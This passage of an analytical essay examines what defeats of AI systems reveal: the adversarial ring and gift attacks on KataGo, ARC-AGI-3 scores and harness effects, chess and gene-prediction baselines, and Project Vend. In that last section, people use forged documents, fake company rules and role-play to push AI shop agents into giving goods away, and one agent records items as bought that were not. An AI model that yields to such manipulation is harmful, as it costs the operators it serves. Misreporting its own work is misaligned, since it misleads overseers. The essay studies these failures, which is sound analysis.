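The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It had never trained against either, and its search kept predicting KataGo's moves. These win rates are low, but one of the researchers points out in the comments on the post that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's best human would rank among the top 250 or so.

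Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the same attack without a computer's help. He won the 14 of 15 games that Marcus reported, playing against the strongest KataGo program then available on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone. He used the same method to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, he played moves in the corners as a distraction while he built the encirclement, and said a human would have found the plan "easy to spot". Other people have since beaten several top programs with the ring attack.

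"Amateur" is slightly misleading here, because the post compares Pelrine's strength to that of an international master at chess, and few casual players could repeat what he did. But the attacking program is weak. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games. When the team put it on a public server for a month, it played more than 2,300 games and ended up with a beginner's rank. These results are non-transitive, since the attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the attacking program. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued that such cycles become rare at high levels of play in games like Go.

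### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions with a ring already on the board, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

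Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on known ring positions | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on known ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
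| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from outside the nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds of attack and defence | The same outside attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

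In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids this. Meanwhile, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

In the second defence, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender, and this cycle ran nine times. The final defender lost only a few games in a hundred to the attackers it had trained against. The ninth attacker, which it had not yet trained against, won 42% of its games after training with about a quarter of the defender's computing power. The defence did help, because the outside attacker failed almost completely once the defender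 searched more deeply. But preparing the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defensive training, so covering a much wider range of attacks this way would take a lot of computing power.

The third defence tested Wu's explanation by using a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly, so counts do not have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of this kind from scratch, and it had the same weakness. It was weaker than KataGo and needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best humans, but the result is still good evidence that convolution is not the main cause. It does not rule out the other half of Wu's explanation, because the new program also learned from games against itself, in which large rings are presumably just as rare. Tseng and colleagues also suspect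 this kind of training, since a program that plays only against copies of itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions.

### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The researchers titled their 2022 workshop paper *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Its attack won more than half its games when KataGo searched enough to be "near-superhuman". The 2023 attack worked against far deeper search, and the researchers changed "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman" in the title. The post claiming that there are no superhuman Go AIs used the same results to argue that the best programs are not superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat them.

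One commenter objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that a program had found by using a great deal of computing power. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and that a player who beat Magnus Carlsen using a computer's refutation of one of his openings would still have won. The reply is fairly convincing, since Pelrine had no help during the games and had to fit a general plan to new positions. But the author accepts that if a computer discovered that some strange opening made Carlsen have a stroke, playing it would not really count as beating him.

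Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had started saying "typically superhuman". Wu calls the programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

A match in July 2026 showed how strong KataGo is in ordinary play. Even with a large handicap, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game before winning the next two, as reported in Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin won by avoiding fights and protecting the early lead. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes Shin as the first human to defeat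 KataGo, but Pelrine had already done so.

Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone start to beat KataGo, while Pelrine could give a KataGo program nine stones and still win. Wu's description is consistent with both results, but "no superhuman Go AIs" is consistent only with the second. If large rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, losing all of those games would lower KataGo's overall win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The matches are not strictly comparable, because Shin played a later version and did not try the ring attack. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well the 2026 version would defend against a ring.

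### A missing concept or a fault of any fixed player

The post's author was most surprised that KataGo had failed to learn the concepts of liberties and safe groups. Go has few concepts, and these are among the first that people learn. The author had been "utterly certain" that strong programs had mastered them. KataGo seems to have learned something that matches the real concepts in nearly every normal game but differs from them when a group forms a large ring.

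The nine rounds of training support this reading. The successful rings differed in size, position and especially the shape of the small group inside. People find all of them about equally easy to deal with, but each change gave the defender new trouble. Each defender could still beat all the earlier attackers, contrary to another commenter's prediction on the post that the program would learn to avoid rings in one corner, forget this when the attacker moved to another corner, and repeat the cycle forever. Yet new variations kept working, so the program seems to be learning a long list of special cases without finding the rule that covers them.

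A more forgiving reading is that anyone who searches for long enough will find a fault in a player that never changes. Wang and colleagues assumed KataGo had faults because nobody can compute perfect play in Go. Their attacker played about a million training games against copies of KataGo that learned nothing from losing. No human champion has faced such an opponent. KataGo also began every game against Pelrine with the same weights, so he could use the same plan 15 times. A person would probably have become suspicious after two or three games. Tseng and colleagues suggest that one possible defence is a program that updates itself while an attacker is still learning.

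The frozen weights explain why the trick kept working, but not why it was so simple. A search for faults in Carlsen's chess would surely find some, but the post's author expects that only another top grandmaster could exploit them. This is a plausible guess that nobody has tested. A beginner could have avoided KataGo's mistake, and the missing concept explains that much better than the frozen weights do.

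### What follows for generality

The KataGo case is unusually good evidence for the third premise of the argument from defeat, that the loss reveals a missing ability. KataGo lost under its own rules, with far more search than it needs to beat professionals, and at something much easier than most of what it does well. Such a failure counts against a system's generality if the measure of generality takes into account how hard the failed tasks were. However, KataGo plays only Go, so its defeat doesn't refute any claim to general intelligence.

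The case shows that a player can become extraordinarily skilled without grasping a concept that people find easy. This is a reason to doubt claims that a system must understand the basics because it scores highly.

Gleave thinks that if researchers cannot remove such weaknesses in a domain as simple as Go, they are unlikely to soon remove similar ones from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which users can trick into breaking their rules. This is reasonable as a point about repairs, because Go should be one of the easier places to build a reliable defence. It allows few kinds of move and has a clear winner, and the programs are already superhuman.

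KataGo's failure is much weaker evidence that a broad system lacks some basic concept. KataGo learned about groups only from its own games, which contained hardly any large rings. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the attack, but nobody could explain it to KataGo. Wu had to choose positions by hand and wait months for the network to improve. A language model has very probably been trained on explanations of liberties, and it can write a counting routine that keeps track of the points it has visited. It might still play Go badly or lose to the ring attack, but its gaps would have other causes, and a sentence of explanation might close some of them. Only tests of a particular broad system can show whether it has a gap like KataGo's, and a good test would include explaining the trick to it and then trying the trick again.

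## Frontier models beaten by people and by simple search

Unlike KataGo, frontier models are broad enough for a defeat to count against a claim to general intelligence. For about a year they did very badly at the small puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. People beat them easily, and early on so did programs that were not designed to understand the games. By November 2026 the best models played almost perfectly, so we can now ask what the early defeats showed.

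### The games and the score

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the grid changes only when the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes and movement.

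The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the scoring rule. If a typical person finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the score for that level is

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

Suppose a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100. The ratio is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, so the AI gets 1% for the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between moves at no cost to its score. (The paper's text caps a level at 115%, but the formula as printed squares the cap and would allow 132%.)

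Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. The game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the player finished, and the final score is the average over all games.

Under these rules, an agent that finishes all five levels but always needs ten times as many actions as a person scores 1%, while an agent that finishes the first three at human speed and never solves the other two scores 6/15, or 40%. In practice the first agent would score nothing, because the foundation saves money by stopping a run at five times the median human action count for a level. A low score can therefore mean that a system cannot solve the games or that it needs too many actions to solve them.

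### A small network and a graph search

In July 2025 the foundation released three games as a preview and held back three more for a month-long competition. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists the results on the hidden games, using an earlier version of the score:

| Entry | Method | Levels finished | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network that learns which actions change the picture | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
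| Blind Squirrel | Map of the states seen so far, with a small learned ranking | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of the states seen so far, no training | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

The winner was a convolutional network that used simple reinforcement learning. In one game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which parts of the picture were clickable, and then it mostly clicked those.

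The entry without training, described by Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, is the clearest example of a simple baseline. The program divides the picture into patches of a single colour and hides the status bar, since a bar that counts down would make every picture look new. It sorts the patches into five groups by how much they look like buttons. It also builds a graph, with a point for every picture it has seen and an arrow for every action it has tried. If the current picture has an untried action in the most promising group, the program takes it. Otherwise it follows the shortest known path to a picture that has one. When no untried actions remain in that group, it moves on to the next.

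During the competition, a bug sometimes sent the graph-search program into a loop. In repeat runs afterwards, it finished a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games, including 16 in the hidden games. Rudakov and colleagues also compared it with Fluxonian, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, at about 4,000 actions per game. On the hidden games, the graph search finished ten levels, an agent that moved at random finished six, and Fluxonian finished five.

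The language model did better than its level count alone suggests. Fluxonian finished the fewest levels of the four entries but had the second-highest score, because it wasted far fewer actions. It finished one level fewer than random play, but that comparison is between a single run and the median of five. It was also slow because it had to call the model before each action. In the competition it took only about 4,000 actions per game, out of a maximum of 96,000.

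The graph search needed many steps, with a median of 69,000 on one level. Such a long search could work because the same action in the same situation always had the same result, so what it recorded stayed accurate. ARC Prize later admitted that some of the preview games were "too friendly to random search".

That admission matters for premise 3 of the argument from defeat, which requires the loss to reveal a missing ability. The graph search never works out the rules of a game, so any level it finishes can be finished without understanding them. A language model's failure on such a level is therefore poor evidence that it cannot understand the rules. The model may only have kept a poor record of what it had tried, or run out of time.

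### The launch in March 2026

The foundation made the full set of games harder to search blindly. Its testers ran random play for a million steps and required that it never finish a level beyond the introductory ones. They also aimed to keep the chance of random play solving a level to at most 1 in 10,000. Introductory levels could be easier, and random play solves the first level of one public game 1 time in 355.

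By the launch, people had solved every game, while the best frontier model in the paper's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. The public games have six to ten levels. In games of that length, finishing only the introduction at human speed would earn 2% to 5%, so the models seldom managed even that.

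The human figure is 100% because the foundation kept only games that at least two people had finished, 135 of the 414 candidates it tried out. ARC Prize also published the number of attempts and successes for each of the 25 public games. These total 342 attempts and 145 successes, so participants finished the game in about 42% of attempts.

People were still much better than the models of the time. Most of the people who failed had finished several levels, and they had at most 30 minutes.

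### What the models got wrong

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of play to find out why the models failed. The foundation used AI tools to compare each model's reasoning with a correct strategy, and a person checked the findings.

The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to copy a target by turning a bucket the right way and then dipping it in paint. Opus had noticed by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored zero.

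Both models also mistook the games for ones from their training data. GPT-5.5 treated a game about carrying and reshaping a key as the arcade game Breakout, and used its moves to test the wrong ideas.

The third problem was success for the wrong reason. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching outlines, but Opus kept clicking targets to "fill" them until the run ended.

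ARC Prize thought the two models failed in different ways. Opus became confident in a wrong theory too early. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any of them. In a game based on mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring but then started comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

These observations are better evidence for premise 3 than the scores are. They show that the models were bad at forming a theory of the game from what they saw and revising it when it failed. People did this well enough to finish games that were new to them. The comparison with graph search could not reveal this weakness, because a blind search does not form theories at all.

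### Memory and the harness

Three months after launching GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered another explanation. It found that the foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans that led to those moves. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest part of it.

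When OpenAI changed the two settings responsible, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model produced a sixth as much text and no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

Lost memory would explain well why GPT-5.5 kept mentioning good ideas and then dropping them. It does not explain Opus's mistake about teleporting, because Opus kept its theory for too long. Memory also did not close the whole gap with people, since OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games. The test conditions therefore account for much of the defeat, but not all of it.

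The Decoder reports that the foundation replied that its official scores leave out settings specific to one company so that the comparison between models is fair. This policy is sensible because a harness can contain a great deal of human knowledge about the games, and a high score would then partly measure the people who wrote it. The foundation had already hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, and had tested one of the harnesses on other games. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

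It would be wrong to conclude from Opus's 0% on the first of those games that it lacked the ability to solve it, at least if ability includes what the model can do with help organising its notes. The harness made no difference on the second, which is the public game that only 2 of 14 human participants finished. One model can therefore fail two games in the same test for different reasons, which an average score does not show.

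NVIDIA (2026) reported a larger change, with Claude Opus 5 going from 30% alone to 100% inside NVIDIA's agent system. The two figures almost certainly come from different games, because the 30% is the official result on games that outsiders cannot access, while anyone can run the public ones. The foundation gives no weight to results on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves.

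### GPT-6 Astra and the models of late 2026

GPT-6 Astra made much of this argument obsolete in September 2026. ARC Prize tested it in the standard harness and in the one with OpenAI's memory features, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
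| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra hardly needed to reason before each move. In the standard harness, reasoning effort mattered a lot, but oddly, turning reasoning off altogether gave twice the score of low effort. A plausible explanation is that the standard harness keeps only the model's visible replies, so a model with no private reasoning has to think in those replies and can still read that thinking on the next turn. If so, the standard-harness scores partly measure how well the model copes with losing its earlier reasoning.

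At maximum effort and with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. The foundation found that once a frontier model had figured out how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected even an AI that could solve the games to need many more actions than a person.

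Astra's notes also show that it invented a shorthand for each game, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do. It recorded where things were, what each control did and which moves had to come next, so its play is hard to describe as blind search. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, load and direction.

Astra cost far more per game than the human participants did. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human participants about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. The score does not reflect this difference because it counts only actions.

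By November, other companies had caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The page does not break these scores down by harness, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed OpenAI's memory features to reach 100%. Smaller and cheaper models remained far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, at 2.82% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05%.

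Small systems built for the games did much better than that. Competitors in the foundation's 2026 contest had to run their programs offline on limited hardware. The team at Tufa Labs, whose small network had won the preview, won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Its leading entry in mid-2026 was instead an open language model that played by writing and running short programs. According to ARC Prize, the team found that giving the model hand-made tools lowered its score.

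Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another strong entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. It guesses a rule, tests it with a few moves, and records confirmed and rejected rules in files it can read later. Nobody trained it on the test games. In 2025, the best available approach was searching without understanding, but a year later competitors did far better by having a language model test hypotheses.

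### Which scores can be compared

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That comparison is misleading because Astra's score was obtained with OpenAI's memory features and Sol's with the foundation's harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an enormous rise in two months.

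The games differ as well as the harnesses:

| Date | System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | StochasticGoose | 3 hidden preview games | Its own | 12.58% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 semi-private | Foundation's | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 semi-private | Foundation's | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | Foundation's | 13.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
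| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 55 semi-private | Foundation's | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 55 semi-private | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Tufa Labs | Hidden contest games | Its own | 72.56% |

The foundation keeps "semi-private" games secret but has to show them to the companies' servers when it tests their models. The contest uses another 55 games that almost nobody outside the foundation has seen. The small network's 12.58% in 2025 was 25 times Opus 4.6's score, but the network played different games under an earlier scoring rule, so the two scores are not directly comparable. Even games that kept the same name changed, and one of the preview games had ten levels in 2025 and six at the launch.

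It is unclear whether the public or the hidden games are harder. The paper describes the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games in the same harness, which fits the paper's description.

ARC Prize also changed the human baseline. At first it compared an AI with the second-best of about ten players on each level and gave no extra credit for beating that player. Soon after the launch, it switched to the median player and let an AI score up to 115% for beating that player. ARC Prize says the change added about half a percentage point to scores. That is trivial for Astra but as large as Opus 4.6's entire score.

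Human performance is 100% if measured by the share of games that at least one person finished, 48% by the average tester's score, and 42% by the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that scored 60% would be below human level by the first measure and above it by the other two.

### Why the foundation does not call the result AGI

The foundation had said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove a system was an AGI. It uses Chollet's standard, that an AGI can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The test's 135 closed, predictable puzzle games are only a small sample of those skills. The next tests may cover open-ended invention and how well an AI can improve itself. TNW quotes Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

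The foundation has also said that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra still missed more than a third of the available score. This is a weaker reason because people in the study kept their memories from one move to the next, and the harness with OpenAI's memory features is closer to their conditions in that respect.

In the spring, the foundation presented the gap between people and machines as proof that AGI did not exist. In the autumn, it treated the disappearance of the gap as progress but not proof of AGI. These positions are consistent if doing well on the test is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence. But success at any single game can't be necessary, since people fail many of them. The spring results supported the narrower claim that models which hardly ever got past the introductory level of a new game lacked something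 nearly everyone in the study had.

OpenAI's score in the foundation's own harness rose from 0.20% in the spring to 62.7% in September. GPT-5.4 was bad at learning unfamiliar games, but the September score showed that language models could learn to do it.

### Chess against a program from 1979

ChatGPT lost to Atari's Video Chess in June 2025, although the Atari program looks only a move or two ahead. ChatGPT confused the pieces and at first blamed the game's crude icons, which would have made the confusion a problem with the test. But it did no better after Robert Caruso, the engineer who ran the match, switched to ordinary chess notation. Microsoft's Copilot lost to the same program a few weeks later.

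That makes the handicap explanation less convincing here than it was for ARC-AGI-3. The chatbots had the moves in a form they could read but still could not track the board accurately. This weakness was worse in some models of the time than in others. In August 2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won a knockout chess tournament for language models without losing a game. One of its opponents, Kimi K2, lost all four of its games because it could not produce a legal move.

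Results now depend heavily on whether a model may run code. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs, the model wrote a maze solver for one of the puzzle games, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards moved, and checked its predictions against what happened. It started without the game's rules. The rules of chess are in many books, so writing a chess program that tracks the pieces and looks two moves ahead is a much smaller job, and a model that did so would almost certainly beat the Atari.

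A critic could object that the program would then be winning, not the model. The foundation takes a similar view of Astra's results with code, which it treats as the joint performance of the model and its tools. But if a person needs pen and paper to multiply large numbers, that doesn't show that they can't multiply. It is usually more useful to know what a model can do with tools, though testing it without them reveals more about how it works.

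### Predicting what genes do

Large models have lost to simple methods in biology as well as in games. Biologists can switch individual genes on or off in a cell and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many combinations to test them all, so researchers trained large neural networks on data from millions of cells, hoping the networks would predict the results of new experiments. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested such predictions in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025).

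In one test, experimenters had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models could learn from all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the effects of activating the other half. The baseline added the two genes' separate effects. If activating gene A raises the activity of a third gene by 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, and activating gene B lowers it by 0.2, the baseline predicts a rise of 0.3 for the pair. All the deep models had larger errors than this baseline.

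On its own, this result might reflect the test rather than the models, since addition is hard to beat if most pairs of genes act independently. The researchers therefore also looked at the pairs whose joint effect differed from the sum. Addition cannot predict these differences, so a model with some knowledge of how genes work together should have had its best chance there. The deep models were no better at finding these pairs than a baseline that predicted no change.

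In other tests, the models had to predict the effects of turning down single genes that had not been altered in their training data. A linear formula again did as well as the networks or better. Training on other experiments of this kind improved the formula's predictions more than training on a large atlas of ordinary cells did. The result shows that these particular models had not learned what their developers hoped they would from all that data, though it does not show that neural networks are unsuited to biology.

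### When a simple baseline's win is informative

A simple method can win because the system lacks an ability, or because the test suits the method. Telling which is true depends partly on whether the two competed on equal terms. The graph search in the preview stored every picture it encountered and could make up to 96,000 moves in a game, while the language model it beat made about 4,000. The best check is to remove the suspected handicap and run the contest again. ChatGPT still lost after the switch from icons to ordinary notation, so the icons had not been the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning, which means that much of its earlier failure was not due to an inability to play.

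The scoring rule must also reward the ability in dispute. If that ability is efficient learning, scoring by the number of levels finished favours contestants that can try everything. In the preview, the same language model ranked below the graph search on one measure and above it on the other.

When a baseline can do a task without understanding it, a system that loses to the baseline may lack something other than understanding. The Atari program keeps exact track of the pieces, so losing to it can show that ChatGPT does not. Similarly, losing to the graph search may show that a model does not keep exact track of what it has tried. To show that a system does not understand the rules of a game or the way genes interact, a critic needs cases that a method without understanding gets wrong, such as pairs of genes whose combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects, or game levels with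 too many possible states to search. If the system does well on those cases, its loss elsewhere is a minor fault, but if it fails on them too, the critic has a much stronger case.

The win also has to recur on new tasks, with a baseline chosen in advance. If someone tries fifty simple formulas and reports the one that beat the neural network, the win mostly reflects the number of attempts. The one-level difference between GPT-4.1 and random play compares a single run with the median of five, so it is no evidence that either plays better.

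Even a win that passes all these checks is evidence about only one trained model in one harness. On the same set of games, Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% and Astra scored 62.7% six months later, so a critic must rerun the baseline against today's models before drawing conclusions about them.

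## General-purpose AI agents against people who try to fool them

Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, have let AI agents run small businesses. Customers often tried to cheat the agents, whereas nobody lies to the player in ARC-AGI-3.

### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran the project's first shop for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator in the company's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and not run out of money. It could search the web and ask Andon Labs' staff to do the physical work. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window.

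The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but customers talked it into issuing discount codes, and others then used those codes to argue their own prices down. It gave some things away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. The cubes had begun as one employee's joke, and Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

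Some of Claudius's mistakes involved no trickery. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. So the shop's total loss overstates how often people outwitted Claudius.

An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Employees could predict the error and say what Claudius should have done instead, so it was not an efficient agent relative to them.

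### A manager and a checklist

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up report, describes several changes that Anthropic and Andon Labs then made at once. They moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave it a system for tracking customers and orders, and it could always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before ordering. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened branches in New York and London.

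The manager probably deserves little of the credit. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds, and doubled the number of store credits. A 25% discount on a $4 item costs the shop $1, while a full refund costs $4, so one unnecessary refund cancels out the savings from four refused discounts. Anthropic concedes that the business may have made money despite the manager. Both agents ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots.

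Claudius improved more when a checklist required it to look up prices and delivery dates before promising them. Its prices were then higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. Its customers had also grown tired of haggling, which may explain part of the improvement.

Employees moved on to other tricks. One engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents, Claudius and Seymour Cash, were enthusiastic, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound. He cancelled the contract after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this, confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive, and announced that an employee called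 Mihir had the job. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

### Seventy journalists

Anthropic next lent Claudius to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom with a starting balance of $1,000, and the newspaper reported the results in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). It began with the older version of the agent, which firmly refused to order a PlayStation or cigarettes while only a handful of people could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. Investigations reporter Katherine Long spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free goods. Another journalist cited an invented company rule to tell Claudius that it had to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then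 it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

The newer version, with Seymour Cash in charge, rejected such requests for a while. Long came back with a forged document saying that the company existed to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the newspaper's staff, and with forged minutes of a board meeting that had suspended Seymour Cash's powers. Claudius warned Seymour Cash, its manager, that "This appears to be a fraud attempt", and Seymour Cash told Long to get a named colleague to confirm the meeting. Both reactions were sensible, but after the two agents discussed it further, Seymour Cash accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again.

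### Stores and conferences in 2026

Newer agents have had some success against similar tricks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent buying supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana. It also rejected a request that one editor supported with a forged letter on a hotel's letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff.

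Vendo's refusal is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. Claudius also refused requests for forbidden goods in 2025, but it gave in to pressure on prices. If the letter concerned forbidden goods, Vendo may have refused because of the goods and not because it recognised the letter as a forgery. A forged letter authorising a large discount would have been a better test.

When dozens of requests arrived at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. This failure had little to do with deception. Vendo then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said of the company's vending machine at Anthropic that "I don't actually think humans can do much better". But he has an obvious interest in the comparison, since his company develops agents to run businesses.

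Andon Labs' AI-run store in San Francisco is a rough comparison, because it lost a lot of money even though nobody seems to have been trying to trick it. Its agent, Luna, runs on a Claude model and had $100,000 when the store opened in 2026. By September it had $60,000, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Luna stocked things that few people wanted, and revenue fell far short of the cost of running the AI. It also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up.

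### Simulated markets

Real shops differ in too many ways for a clean comparison between models, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation, described in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500 and one vending machine and tries to end a simulated year with the largest bank balance it can. It finds suppliers on the internet and bargains with them by email. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or make an attractive offer and then try to change the terms. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

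The results below, from September 2026, are averages over five or six runs:

| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
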